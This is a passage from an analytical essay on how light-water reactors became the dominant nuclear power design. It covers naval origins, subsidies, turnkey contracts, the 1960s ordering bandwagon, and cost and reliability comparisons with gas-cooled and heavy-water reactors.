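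Light-water reactors therefore reached the market by two routes. The naval programme led directly to the pressurised-water reactor, which is now much more common than the boiling-water reactor. The basic idea of the boiling-water reactor came from experiments at a government laboratory, although its builders used enriched uranium from the weapons programme and zirconium from the naval programme.

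### How a carrier engine became a power station

Rickover had also wanted a reactor for aircraft carriers. TIME reported that the Navy had been considering a nuclear carrier for four years when the Commission hired Westinghouse to build a reactor for large ships. In the spring of 1953, two years into the work, Defense Secretary Charles Wilson cancelled the military requirement for it, and the project slowed drastically. Later that year TIME reported that the project was being revived as a 60,000-kilowatt civilian power plant, with Westinghouse as the builder and Rickover in charge.

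Rickover had headed offices in both the Bureau of Ships and the Commission since 1949, so the Commission could give the job to an existing, experienced team. The Commission also had a partly designed large reactor. No rival could offer as much. An experimental breeder reactor cooled by liquid metal had generated the first nuclear electricity in the United States in 1951, but it produced only enough for its own building.

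Many of the Commission's reactor specialists would have preferred to test several types on a small scale first. A full-size plant would absorb money and scarce engineers, and they doubted that this design would ever produce cheap power. The Commission's own plan of early 1954 shows how little it expected. As the American Nuclear Society's *Eisenhower's Atomic Power for Peace* recounts, the Commission ranked the plan's five reactor types by their long-term chances of competing:

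1. Homogeneous reactor, with the fuel dissolved in its liquid moderator
2. Fast breeder reactor
3. Boiling-water reactor
4. Sodium-graphite reactor
5. Pressurised-water reactor

The Commission thus backed the pressurised-water plant for some reason other than its expected place in the market. The ranking is much weaker evidence that the plant was the worst of the five. The Commission ranked them before anyone had run a commercial station of any type, and its first choice never became a commercial product. The decision also did not immediately deprive the alternatives of support, since the Commission eventually built all five projects in the plan.

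The reason was largely prestige. The Soviet Union had tested its first thermonuclear device in August 1953, and Britain was already building a nuclear station. According to TIME, Thomas Murray, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, argued that the United States needed success in atomic power to lead in peace as well as in war. What is Nuclear's *Notes on Atoms for Peace and War*, which summarises the Commission's official history, says that a briefing on thermonuclear weapons a week after his election pushed President Eisenhower to seek a peaceful achievement too. In December 1953 he offered at the United Nations to share civilian nuclear technology. Having a working plant within a few years therefore mattered more than having a better one later.

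Work at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, began on 6 September 1954, according to the official summary history *The United States' Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984* (Holl, Anders and Buck, 1985). Eisenhower started the work remotely by passing a "neutron wand" over a counter. The station first supplied electricity in December 1957. By then the Soviet Union had run a small nuclear power station for three years and Britain a larger one for more than a year, so the United States lost the race to be first.

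Shippingport's designers adapted the ship reactor for use on land. They surrounded a small amount of highly enriched uranium with a much larger amount of natural uranium, which would have made little sense in a ship. They also developed fuel made of uranium dioxide pellets in zirconium-alloy tubes, which light-water reactors still use. The naval version was revived too. According to the Idaho National Laboratory, Westinghouse built a prototype with two pressurised-water reactors for the carrier Enterprise, and the prototype started up in 1958. Naval and civilian reactors continued to share a manufacturer and much of their technology.

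### Did Soviet engineers reach the same answer independently?

The Soviet Union also developed a pressurised-water power reactor, the VVER, but its engineers had a navy behind them and some knowledge of American work. The VVER is therefore weaker evidence that the design was simply better than it would be if they had developed it without either influence.

Stalin approved a nuclear submarine project in September 1952. A land prototype with a pressurised-water reactor started in 1956, and the first Soviet nuclear submarine sailed under its own power in 1958. The Kurchatov Institute in Moscow directed the scientific work on both the submarine reactor and the VVER. The first VVER, a 210-megawatt unit, began operating in 1964. Soviet designers thus worked close to a naval reactor programme, much as Westinghouse's designers did.

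The Soviet designers also knew what the Americans were doing. The American press reported on Rickover's reactor in 1953, and in 1955 the United Nations brought Soviet and American engineers together in Geneva, at the first of several conferences that helped make pressurised water the favoured design for large power stations. The Soviet designers still did the detailed engineering themselves. They arranged the fuel in hexagonal bundles where Westinghouse used square ones, laid the steam generators on their sides and chose a different zirconium alloy. The VVER was not a copy, but it isn't fully independent evidence in favour of pressurised water.

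The case that light water was chosen on technical merit is much stronger for submarines. The Soviet Navy also tried liquid metal, in its case a mixture of lead and bismuth. In 1968, impurities in this coolant blocked part of a reactor on the submarine K-27, and the accident killed several of the crew. The navy later built seven fast submarines with the same kind of coolant before going back to water. Every country with nuclear submarines now powers them with pressurised-water reactors.

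In the Soviet Union, the military gave both competing reactor types a head start, and a shortage of factories decided how many of each the country built. By 1965 only one Soviet factory could make good enough pressure vessels for the first type, the VVER, which threatened the country's building plans. The government therefore added a second type, the RBMK, which used a graphite moderator, needed no large pressure vessel and drew on the design of reactors that made plutonium for weapons. An RBMK later exploded at Chernobyl, yet Russia planned to continue the line until the mid-2000s.

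Britain's experience shows that a naval programme was not enough to decide the civilian choice. The Royal Navy put its first nuclear submarine into service in 1963 with an American pressurised-water reactor and then used British-built ones. Yet British utilities kept ordering gas-cooled graphite reactors through the 1970s, and the country's only pressurised-water power station did not open until 1995. One likely reason is that Rolls-Royce led the work on Britain's submarine reactors while other companies built its power stations. In the United States, Westinghouse and General Electric did both, so the engineers who had learned to handle hot pressurised water at the Navy's expense worked for the companies that would soon seek civilian customers.

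## How subsidies and fixed-price sales made light water the standard

By 1958 Westinghouse and General Electric could build light-water reactors, but hardly any utility would buy one without help. Electricity from Shippingport cost several times as much as electricity from coal, and Britain and France were ahead with gas-cooled graphite reactors that ran on natural uranium. Ten years later light water was the standard choice in the United States and would soon be the standard in most of Western Europe. Governments paid for part of that change, and the two manufacturers spent more on it than they had intended.

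### Selling light water to Europe

At the start of 1958 France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg formed the European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom. The Suez crisis had interrupted their oil supplies just over a year earlier, and they wanted another source of power. That November Euratom and the United States agreed on a joint programme to build about 1,000 megawatts of American-type reactors, most of it by the end of 1963.

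The American terms were generous. The Export-Import Bank, a US government lender, offered up to $135 million towards construction. The Atomic Energy Commission offered up to 30,000 kilograms of uranium-235 over twenty years, with deferred payment, and guaranteed the fuel's performance for up to $90 million.

The fuel terms did the most to favour light water over other types. A natural-uranium reactor is bigger and costs more to build, but its fuel is cheaper and doesn't have to come from the United States. Long contracts for cheap enriched uranium took away much of that advantage. The size of the subsidy depends on how much of the cost of the weapons programme's enrichment plants is assigned to civilian customers, but no European government could match the price. In Arthur's model, the subsidy narrowed the preference gap that kept European buyers with gas-graphite, so light water needed a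 smaller lead for them to switch.

The first result was the Garigliano plant in southern Italy. Its Italian owner invited international bids, and General Electric won with a 150-megawatt boiling-water reactor. The World Bank lent $40 million towards the plant, its only loan for a nuclear power station, and the plant began supplying electricity in 1964. The joint programme produced two more plants, at Gundremmingen in West Germany and Chooz in France. The three plants provided a little over 600 megawatts in total, and none was ready by the end of 1963. But they gave European utilities and engineering firms practical experience of American designs.

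### The turnkey plants

The Atomic Energy Commission had shared the cost of small demonstration plants in the United States since 1955. Utilities expected larger plants to cost less per kilowatt, but they wouldn't take the risk of building the first ones. *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power* (Montgomery and Quirk, 1978) describes how orders stopped until 1962, when Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy earmarked $20 million for commercial-size light-water plants. The money went to Connecticut Yankee and to San Onofre in California. Westinghouse sold both under turnkey contracts, which fixed the price in advance and left the builder to pay for any overrun. After the subsidy, the two plants cost the utilities about $180 per kilowatt, compared with $110 to $160 for coal plants.

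In December 1963 General Electric agreed to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for $132 per kilowatt, with no subsidy from the Atomic Energy Commission. Nuclear fuel was already cheaper than coal, so the plant was expected to produce cheaper electricity overall. Montgomery and Quirk call it the first nuclear unit chosen for its economic advantages alone. Westinghouse had to offer similar prices to stay in the market.

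General Electric's engineers expected to lose money on Oyster Creek, but thought that if they sold two more plants like it, experience would lower their costs enough to break even on the three. The company also feared that each month without orders made it more likely that a competing technology would overtake its own. One of its vice-presidents, John McKitterick, later compared its position to a lump of butter sitting in the sun. Devanney argues in *Where did the turnkey contracts go?* that the manufacturers would also accept a loss on a plant to secure a profitable contract to supply its fuel.

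Liebowitz and Margolis describe selling the first units below cost as a remedy for harmful lock-in, but General Electric did this with a technology that was already ahead. The tactic works for any company that can afford the losses. Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues (2016) conclude in *Innovation Pathway Study*, a history written for the US Department of Energy, that General Electric and Westinghouse could sustain losses that other reactor companies could not. A better reactor might therefore have lost to light water if its maker had less money.

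Sources count either 13 or 14 turnkey plants. As Gillespie and colleagues explain, the difference comes from one contract that capped the price instead of fixing it. This was probably the contract for Indian Point 2, near New York City, which Montgomery and Quirk mark as a doubtful case. If a turnkey contract means a price fixed in advance, the right count is 13, seven from General Electric and six from Westinghouse. For these 13, Montgomery and Quirk compare the costs that the utilities reported with the Atomic Energy Commission's later estimates of what the builders spent, in millions of dollars:

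| Plant | Builder | Utility's reported cost | Builder's estimated cost | Estimated loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oyster Creek | General Electric | 91 | 170 | 79 |
| Dresden 2 and 3 | General Electric | 230 | 413 | 183 |
| Millstone 1 | General Electric | 97 | 182 | 85 |
| Quad Cities 1 and 2 | General Electric | 250 | 448 | 198 |
| Monticello | General Electric | 105 | 168 | 63 |
| San Onofre 1 | Westinghouse | 97 | 131 | 34 |
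| Connecticut Yankee | Westinghouse | 92 | 149 | 57 |
| Ginna | Westinghouse | 83 | 161 | 78 |
| Robinson 2 | Westinghouse | 78 | 179 | 101 |
| Point Beach 1 and 2 | Westinghouse | 128 | 329 | 201 |

The losses add up to $1.08 billion, and executives of the two companies also put them at around $1 billion. The estimates for single plants are much less reliable. A Westinghouse executive said San Onofre made a good profit and Connecticut Yankee a modest one, but the table shows a combined loss of $91 million on the two plants. Devanney, who campaigns for nuclear power, puts Oyster Creek's contract price at $60 million and cites a cost of at most $90 million, which would make the loss $30 million or less. The companies clearly lost a great deal, but the billion-dollar total is only a rough guess.

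### Orders ahead of experience

Utilities reacted cautiously to Oyster Creek. They ordered no reactors in 1964 and seven in 1965. Then the market took off, and it kept growing after General Electric stopped offering turnkey contracts in June 1966 and Westinghouse in practice did the same. Montgomery and Quirk give these figures for the United States:

| Year | Reactors ordered | Reactors in commercial operation at year's end | Their total capacity (megawatts) |
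| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1963 | 4 | 5 | 780 |
| 1964 | 0 | 8 | 830 |
| 1965 | 7 | 9 | 902 |
| 1966 | 21 | 10 | 992 |
| 1967 | 31 | 9 | 1,004 |
| 1968 | 16 | 10 | 2,007 |
| 1969 | 8 | 12 | 3,267 |

In 1968, the largest American light-water reactor with a full year of operation behind it produced 200 megawatts, while the average reactor ordered that year was to produce 926. The combined capacity of all the commercial reactors running in the country at the end of 1967 was about that of one such plant. Engineers could not simply enlarge the old designs, because a bigger core needs a bigger pressure vessel and gives off more decay heat after shutdown.

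Buyers had no good way to find out what these plants would cost. Gillespie and colleagues find that about 45 utilities had ordered or built nuclear plants by the time Oyster Creek entered commercial operation at the end of 1969. Utilities also reported the fixed price they had paid for turnkey plants, so the first large plants to be finished looked cheap however much their builders had lost. Nine Mile Point in New York State, which came into service the same year as Oyster Creek, showed what a plant cost without a price guarantee. General Electric supplied boiling-water reactors of similar size for both, but Nine Mile Point cost $262 per kilowatt and Oyster Creek $163.

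The government knew no more about costs than the utilities did. In 1968 the Atomic Energy Commission ordered its first cost study intended for publication. The study put a 1,000-megawatt plant at about $135 per kilowatt, less than the utilities expected, partly because it assumed no inflation. A second study in June 1969 raised the figure to $250.

A few people gave warnings. Philip Sporn of American Electric Power, a large utility, suggested in 1964 that competition might be pushing a manufacturer to take risks on price that it couldn't take repeatedly. General Electric acknowledged in its 1967 annual report that commitments made to win customers were still reducing its earnings. The president of the National Coal Association, who had an interest in selling coal, drew attention to that passage. By contrast, the physicist Alvin Weinberg, who had first proposed pressurised water for submarines,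 was reported in 1966 as saying that the reactors ordered that year would make electricity for 25% less than coal.

Once the turnkey offers ended, utilities carried the risk. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs* lists the separate agreements a utility then had to make with a reactor supplier, a firm to design the rest of the plant and a builder. Few utilities had managed such a project before, and half of those that went nuclear bought only one reactor. The average cost estimate for plants ordered in 1967 rose from $148 per kilowatt in January 1968 to $319 five years later. Plants built without turnkey contracts cost two to three times the turnkey prices, although general inflation accounts for some of the difference. American utilities placed 123 orders between the start of 1963 and the end of 1971, by which time Montgomery and Quirk's cost data include only two large plants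 completed on non-turnkey contracts.

### France, Britain and Canada

France had developed gas-graphite reactors partly to avoid depending on American uranium, and President Charles de Gaulle supported them for that reason. The national utility, Électricité de France, came to prefer light water because it expected the plants to be cheaper, and it had a share in the light-water plant at Chooz. The government abandoned gas-graphite in November 1969, seven months after de Gaulle resigned. Cowan links the decision to de Gaulle's death, but he died a year after it, in November 1970. His resignation probably mattered because it removed the design's most powerful defender, but the utility had been pressing for the change while he was still in office. Gas-graphite also had little prospect of export sales to weigh against the utility's case. France had sold a plant to Spain in 1967, and nobody sold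 another.

Britain took longer to adopt light water. Its first commercial stations were Magnox reactors, which used natural uranium fuel, a graphite moderator and carbon dioxide coolant. In 1965 the state electricity board compared an American boiling-water reactor with a British successor to Magnox, the advanced gas-cooled reactor (AGR), and judged that the AGR would produce slightly cheaper electricity. It ordered two for Dungeness, to start in 1970, but neither produced electricity until 1983. The government chose a heavy-water design in 1974, dropped it a few years later, ordered more AGRs and finally approved a single pressurised-water station.

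The Dungeness order was an even bigger increase in scale than the American ones. The only working AGR was a prototype of about 30 megawatts, and each new reactor was meant to produce about 600, twenty times as much. So overconfidence about size and cost was not limited to light water or to turnkey sales. But American utilities could spread the risk over several manufacturers and dozens of sites, while Britain's problems were concentrated in one small family of reactors, which left it with little to show foreign customers.

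Canada continued to build heavy-water reactors. Its CANDU design runs on natural uranium and holds the fuel in hundreds of narrow pressure tubes, so Canada needed neither an enrichment plant nor a factory able to forge huge pressure vessels. A government company developed the design, and Ontario's public utility was a dependable customer, buying most of the early plants. The four reactors of the first large station, Pickering, began operating between 1971 and 1973. In Arthur's terms, Canadian buyers preferred heavy water so strongly that light water's lead elsewhere didn't change their choice. By the end of 1975, CANDU was light water's only remaining potential competitor on the world market.

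### What the subsidies and the losses explain

Most accounts of the boom mention government subsidy. AIER (2026), an American free-market think tank, emphasises state regulation of electricity prices and the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which capped what a nuclear operator would have to pay after an accident. State regulators let a utility earn a return on its investment, so it could expect customers to cover much of the cost of an experimental plant. The lowest estimate that Gillespie and colleagues cite for the benefit of the liability cap up to 2005 is about $14 billion in 2010 dollars, compared with $12.7 billion for the Atomic Energy Commission's known research on civilian reactors from 1954 to 1972. Both General Electric and Westinghouse told Congress that they wouldn't sell reactors without liability protection.

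These two policies would have helped any type of reactor, so they explain why utilities chose nuclear plants over coal but not why they chose light water. The subsidies that favoured light water were the naval work, the supply of enriched uranium and the $20 million of 1962. But the Commission had also paid for demonstration plants of other types. When General Electric made its offer in 1963, those plants were unfinished, in technical trouble or already abandoned, so some of light water's advantage that year was that it worked, thanks in part to the Navy.

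Learning explains less than the theory of lock-in would lead one to expect. Experience with large plants can't have attracted the buyers of 1966 and 1967, because nobody had any yet. Costs also didn't fall as orders accumulated. Montgomery and Quirk attribute most of the cost increase before 1970 to bottlenecks in factories, building labor and the Commission's licensing staff, all overwhelmed by the rush of orders. A trade survey in 1970 found 21 plants delayed by the late delivery of pressure vessels. In Arthur's model, a technology that becomes more expensive as it spreads should lose buyers to its rivals. This didn't happen to light water, partly because most of the bottlenecks would have delayed other reactor types too, and partly because a utility that gave up on light water had almost nobody else to buy from.

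Montgomery and Quirk doubt that the manufacturers deliberately set low prices to commit utilities to their reactors and then charge more later. Westinghouse blamed its overruns on labour costs, which rose by about 5% a year before 1967 and 30% a year afterwards, and on lower productivity, tougher licensing and the environmental movement. These problems became serious only after the turnkey offers had ended, and the manufacturers could predict them no better than the utilities could. Montgomery and Quirk suggest that the turnkey plants were in effect privately funded demonstration projects. Once the manufacturers had shown that large reactors could work, utilities took back the risk of overruns because they could pass higher costs on to their customers.

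Devanney blames regulators for the end of fixed-price offers, since no company can safely promise a price if the government may change the safety rules after the contract is signed. This helps explain why the offers never came back, but it is less convincing about why they ended, because General Electric withdrew in June 1966 and the most expensive rule changes came after 1970.

The low prices still worked as a loss leader, whatever the manufacturers intended. Irvin Bupp, formerly of the Atomic Energy Commission, and Jean-Claude Derian, formerly of its French counterpart, made this central to their book *Light Water* (1978). Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance*, a series of commentaries on the book, says one of the book's main themes is that the industry fixated on a single technology too early and then scaled it up too fast. According to a summary in The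 Texas Observer (1979), buyers took the turnkey sales as proof that light water was commercially sound. Utilities then ordered plants without guaranteed prices, and two more manufacturers entered the market and tried to underbid the leaders. Falling cost estimates brought in more orders, which made the estimates look more credible. Bupp and Derian called this the "Great Bandwagon Market".

Economists later described a similar process, called an information cascade. Suppose that each utility makes its own rough study of whether a reactor will pay, and that all the studies are equally reliable. A utility whose own study is discouraging sees that two others have ordered. If it assumes that their studies were favourable, the favourable studies outnumber its own two to one, so it orders as well. Every later utility then orders whatever its own study shows, so the later orders add no evidence that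 reactors will pay. The utilities may all be wrong even though each is acting sensibly on what it knows.

In Arthur's model each sale makes the technology better for the next buyer, whereas in a cascade it only makes the technology look better. Good evidence about costs could in principle have stopped the rush at any point, but it arrived after more than a hundred orders. By then light-water reactors had factories, trained engineers and licensing procedures, which gave later buyers solid reasons to choose the same type. Bupp and Derian's account fits the timing of the orders better than learning or subsidy does, but it still depends on the turnkey prices to explain why the rush was for light water, and on the earlier subsidies to explain why light water was ready to sell.

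### The orders for gas-cooled reactors

Between 1971 and 1974, American utilities ordered about ten large reactors cooled by helium and moderated by graphite from General Atomic, a company in San Diego. This suggests that they were not locked in to light water by the late 1960s. The new reactors were to produce up to 1,160 megawatts each, but the company had only one plant in operation, a 40-megawatt reactor at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, and was still building a 330-megawatt one, Fort St. Vrain in Colorado.

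Within a few years General Atomic had lost all of these orders. After the oil crisis of 1973, electricity demand grew much more slowly and borrowing became expensive, so utilities cancelled reactors of all types. In 1975 and 1976 they cancelled nine more reactors than they ordered. The estimated cost of Fort St. Vrain also rose, from $209 per kilowatt in 1967 to $694 in 1975. General Atomic's owners, Gulf Oil and Royal Dutch Shell, could have paid for some early losses, but only a long run of sales would have made that worthwhile. The light-water manufacturers suffered in the same slump but survived because dozens of their plants were already running and more than a hundred were still on order or under construction, which kept their factories and engineers busy.

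For *ERDA's Role in the Development and Acceptance of Light Water Reactors* (1977), MIT's LWR Study Group interviewed nearly 60 organisations involved in nuclear power. The group concluded that even an advanced version of CANDU, a reactor with a good operating record in Canada, had little chance in the United States, because it couldn't enter the market in time and no American company would support it. Light-water manufacturers were also insecure. Reactors made up no more than about a tenth of any main manufacturer's business, and with so few new orders, these companies had less and less reason to invest in improving them.

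## Was light water the worse choice on cost and reliability?

By the mid-1970s, an American utility that wanted a nuclear plant could buy almost nothing but a light-water reactor. Whether this harmed utilities depends on how well the rejected types would have served them. Engineers tried to predict this in the 1950s, and operators later built up performance records for heavy-water, gas-graphite and light-water reactors. A buyer in 1960 had the predictions but not the records, so a choice that looks poor today may have been reasonable then.

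### The estimates of the 1950s

Between 1951 and 1953, teams from American industry studied several reactor types and found boiling water the cheapest, at 6.4 mills (0.64 US cents) per kilowatt-hour. James Lane of Oak Ridge gave very different figures at the 1955 Geneva conference. A study called Project Size-Up compared gas-graphite with light water under both British and American conditions.

| Estimate (mills per kilowatt-hour) | Gas-graphite | Light water |
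| --- | --- | --- |
| Industry teams, 1951–53 | – | 6.4 |
| Lane, 1955 | 4.7 | 14.7 |
| Project Size-Up, Britain | 8.0 | 13.1 |
| Project Size-Up, United States | 17.9 | 19.6 |

Gas-graphite was cheaper in all three direct comparisons, but this is weak evidence that the United States knowingly took the more expensive reactor. The estimates run from 6.4 to 19.6 mills for light water and from 4.7 to 17.9 for gas-graphite. Each range spans 13.2 mills, which is more than the largest gap between the two types in any one comparison, 10 mills.

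Much of the disagreement probably came from assumptions about finance. The cost of a unit of electricity is roughly

(building cost per kilowatt × annual charge) / (8,760 × load factor) + fuel and running costs

The annual charge is the percentage of the building cost that the owner must recover each year to pay lenders, shareholders and taxes. The load factor is the plant's actual output as a share of what it would produce at full power for all 8,760 hours of the year.

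Suppose a gas-graphite plant costs $400 per kilowatt to build and 2 mills per kilowatt-hour to fuel and run, while a light-water plant costs $250 and 4.5 mills. (These numbers are invented, but gas-graphite plants did cost more to build and less to fuel.) Both run at a load factor of 80%. With an annual charge of 7% on the construction cost, gas-graphite electricity costs 6.0 mills per kilowatt-hour and light-water electricity costs 7.0. At 14%, they cost 10.0 and 9.5 mills, so light water becomes cheaper even though the reactors are the same.

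Britain's state-owned electricity industry could borrow on government terms, whereas most American utilities had to pay shareholders and taxes. Project Size-Up's figures fit this explanation, since moving from British to American conditions added 9.9 mills to the cost of gas-graphite power and only 6.5 to that of light water.

Fuel prices were also partly political. The American government set the price of enriched uranium. Governments wanted plutonium for weapons, so planners could deduct the expected income from selling it from their cost estimates, as Britain's planners did in 1955. Neither country yet had a working nuclear power station against which to check the estimates made up to that year.

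A careful buyer could have concluded that gas-graphite was the better choice in Britain and that the two types were about equal in the United States. A gap of 1.7 mills meant little because estimates for the same reactor differed by more than 10 mills.

### What the demonstration plants added

The Atomic Energy Commission also tried to settle the question by building reactors, and it backed other designs as well as light water. EPRI (2020), the research institute of the American electricity industry, calculates that more than half of industry's investment in the Commission's cooperative demonstration programme went to those other designs.

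Most of these projects went badly. The sodium-graphite plant at Hallam, Nebraska, followed a successful small experiment, but Gillespie and colleagues report that its designers changed much of the design and that equipment later failed. The Commission gave up on the type in 1964. The reactor at Piqua, Ohio, which used an organic liquid as its moderator, did not sustain a chain reaction until two years after its builders had finished it. The Fermi 1 fast breeder near Detroit went ahead although the Commission's safety advisers had asked for more research, and part of its core melted in 1966. Two heavy-water projects also ran late and had trouble operating.

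Gillespie and colleagues conclude that light water was the most economical and reliable type in both the experiments and the demonstrations. That was a good reason for an American utility to prefer it in 1963, but it is weaker evidence about the types themselves, because each rival was tried only once or twice. Hallam failed partly because it departed from a design that had worked. Cowan describes a planner who drops a good technology after an unlucky trial, and that planner would have seen similar results.

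Two rivals to light water, the British gas-cooled reactor and Canada's heavy-water CANDU, reached commercial use abroad. *Assessing Government and Industry Roles to Accelerate Commercialization of Advanced Reactors* reports that the United States, Britain and Canada each took a different reactor type from basic principles to commercial use, in just over a decade on average. EPRI puts the time at 12 years for the British reactor and 16 for CANDU. So if light water did beat a better reactor, these two are real candidates.

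### Which type ran best?

Cowan's case against light water relied partly on load factors, which he reported as 63% for light water and gas-graphite and 73% for heavy water. A plant at 73% produces 16% more electricity than a plant of the same size at 63%, so a utility could pay 16% more to build it and have the same building cost per unit of electricity. Operators can refuel heavy-water reactors without shutting them down, which would help explain their higher load factor.

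Ontario Hydro, the province's public utility, ran most of the world's large heavy-water reactors, while dozens of utilities, many of them new to the technology, ran light-water ones. The ten-point gap could therefore reflect Ontario Hydro's skill as an operator as easily as the reactor design.

Later records don't show the gap. IAEA's *Table 15. Cumulative Performance Factors for Non-Prototype Reactors up to 2003* gives these lifetime load factors:

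| Type | Size (megawatts) | Reactors | Lifetime load factor to 2003 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pressurised water | 600 and over | 187 | 75.5% |
| Pressurised water | 100–599 | 24 | 78.5% |
| Heavy water | 600 and over | 18 | 80.0% |
| Heavy water | 100–599 | 19 | 66.0% |
| Advanced gas-cooled (AGR) | All | 14 | 68.2% |
| Older gas-cooled | 100–599 | 8 | 72.1% |

Large heavy-water reactors still did better than large pressurised-water ones, but small heavy-water reactors did much worse. Weighting each group by its capacity and years of operation gives an average of about 76% for both types. Nuclear Engineering International's *Nuclear reactor performance by vendors*, which counts every reactor equally, puts the lifetime average of Canadian-supplied heavy-water reactors at 70.8% up to 2004. The average for all types in the magazine's series was 71.9%. Gas-graphite reactors, the favourite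 in the 1950s estimates, performed worse on the IAEA's figures.

More recent figures show how much depends on things other than reactor type. IAEA's *Energy Availability Factor* measures the share of maximum output that plants were able to supply, whether or not the grid took it. These are its averages for 2022 to 2024 in countries where one type makes up all or nearly all of the fleet:

| Country | Main type | Reactors | Availability |
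| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Light water | 94 | 93.2% |
| France | Light water | 56 | 62.5% |
| Romania | Heavy water | 2 | 89.5% |
| Canada | Heavy water | 19 | 68.2% |
| United Kingdom | AGR | 11 | 74.1% |

French operators had shut many reactors to look for cracked pipes, and Canadian operators had shut several to rebuild them. The difference between the American and French light-water fleets is about 31 points, three times the gap Cowan found between reactor types.

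Light-water reactors also had a lot of room to improve when Cowan wrote. According to the World Nuclear Association, the average capacity factor for all reactors has risen in every decade since the 1970s, with the biggest gains in the 1980s and 1990s, and reached 83.7% in 2025. A comparison made in 1990 measured most light-water plants before or during this improvement.

### Ontario's sums

Cowan also cited a cost comparison by Ontario Hydro that favoured heavy water. The utility knew its own costs well, but it had no light-water plants, so its figures for those came from elsewhere. It had also committed its nuclear programme to CANDU. Because it was publicly owned, it could borrow cheaply, which favours plants that cost more to build and less to fuel. A private American utility might have reached the opposite conclusion from the same engineering data.

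The comparison also came too early to include the full cost of keeping the reactors running. Neutrons gradually stretch and weaken the pressure tubes that hold CANDU's fuel, and one tube burst at the Pickering station in 1983. Replacing the tubes requires a long shutdown, usually midway through a reactor's life. In 1997 Ontario Hydro decided to shut down seven of its older reactors because of poor performance and management, and some never ran again.

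South Korea offers a fairer comparison, because the same national utility has run both types. It built four CANDU reactors and more than twenty pressurised-water ones, and all its newer orders have been for pressurised water. This suggests that heavy water had no large cost advantage, though it doesn't prove that pressurised water was cheaper, since by then Korea had factories and export plans built around it.

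### Experience helped, and costs still rose

Economists found that light-water reactors improved with experience, as a theory of lock-in requires. William Mooz of the RAND Corporation and Martin Zimmerman each analysed the construction costs of American light-water plants and found that, other things being equal, plants cost less when the firms in charge had built others. Paul Joskow and George Rozanski found that plants' output rose with operating experience.

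Over the same period, the plants became far more expensive. Gillespie and colleagues report that the average inflation-adjusted cost rose by 440% between plants started in 1966–67 and those started in 1974–75. They also give an average rise of 14% a year, which is inconsistent with the first figure because eight years at that rate would not quite triple the cost. Even the smaller figure is a severe increase, and buyers had expected costs to fall.

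Both findings can be true. Suppose an experienced builder saves 10% each time its experience doubles, which takes three years, while the cost of every plant rises by 9% a year. The builder's costs fall relative to its competitors' but still rise by about 17% over the three years.

The 9% is close to what the Energy Information Administration, the US government's energy statistics office, found in a study that Gillespie and colleagues reproduce. For plants of the same size that took equally long to build, each year's delay in starting added about 9% to the cost. The study estimated two further relationships:

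cost per kilowatt ∝ size^−0.569 × construction time^1.210

construction time ∝ size^0.732

The first formula implies that doubling a reactor's size cuts its cost per kilowatt by a third if construction takes no longer. But the second implies that construction takes two-thirds longer. Combining them gives an exponent for size of −0.569 + 1.210 × 0.732, or about 0.32, so a reactor twice as large costs about 25% more per kilowatt. Utilities ordered huge plants in the 1960s largely because they expected larger plants to cost less per kilowatt.

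The same study found no statistically significant saving from hiring an experienced contractor, which casts some doubt on Mooz's and Zimmerman's result. Only 7 of the 61 utilities with nuclear plants managed their own construction, so the finding applies to most of the industry. About three-quarters of the cost increase came from using more land, labour, materials and equipment. New safety rules, design changes and poor productivity could all have increased the use of these inputs, and Gillespie and colleagues can't separate their effects.

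Rising costs don't refute the theory of lock-in if they affect every reactor type alike. Some of the increase probably did, since gas-cooled projects in Britain and Colorado also overran badly. But the American record doesn't show each light-water plant making the next one cheaper and so extending light water's lead over its rivals. Experience did more to make light water reliable and familiar than to lower its cost, and a utility could at least find out what was likely to go wrong with it.

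Construction times today also vary widely within and between reactor types. Zhangzhou 2, a pressurised-water reactor that joined the Chinese grid in 2025, took 62 months to build, according to the World Nuclear Association, which links such speed to building standard designs in series. Rajasthan 7, an Indian heavy-water reactor that started the same year, took 163 months. The Vogtle project in the US state of Georgia also used pressurised water but finished seven years late. These examples suggest that steadily building one design can still produce the learning that American utilities missed.

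### Rickover's paper reactors

The best-known defence of light water comes from Hyman Rickover, who had an obvious interest in it. In 1953 he contrasted reactors that exist only on paper with reactors that people are building. *Paper reactors and paper tigers* (John Q, 2025) quotes his description of each. A paper reactor is small, cheap, simple, quick to build and needs hardly any development, while a practical reactor is late, expensive, heavy and complicated, and its engineers are struggling with apparently trivial problems such as corrosion.

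Rickover argued that a design's faults show up only when someone builds it, so comparing light water's real costs with a rival's projected costs favours the rival. Hallam is one example. Another is the pebble-bed reactor, a helium-cooled type whose fuel comes in balls containing graphite. John Q, who is generally sceptical of new nuclear projects, notes that a German prototype ran for 21 years without leading to a commercial plant, and that South Africa abandoned its attempt in 2010 after 16 years. A Chinese demonstration plant has been available less than a quarter of the time.

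But CANDU and the British gas-cooled reactors were practical reactors too, so the argument is no reason to prefer light water to them. It also counts against the light-water boom, because when American utilities ordered 900-megawatt plants in 1967, nobody had run one that size, and the low cost estimates that attracted the utilities were for paper reactors in Rickover's sense. And if buyers always trust the design with the longest record, whoever builds first gets an advantage that has little to do with merit.

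Another possible defence of light water is that an industry gains from settling on one design, even if it isn't the best one. Arthur's table with one type of buyer shows how this could be right. If his hundred buyers split evenly between the two technologies and stay split, neither technology gets far enough along its learning curve, and their total payoff is only 1,100, compared with 1,450 if they all take the inferior one.

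The benefits of standardization are a reason to settle on one type of reactor, but not necessarily light water, since Canada settled on heavy water. American utilities also standardized only partly. They converged on light water but bought reactors from four manufacturers, in rapidly growing sizes, and had different firms design the rest of each plant. They therefore gave up much of the benefit of variety without getting the full benefit of a standard design.

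### Which degree of path dependence?

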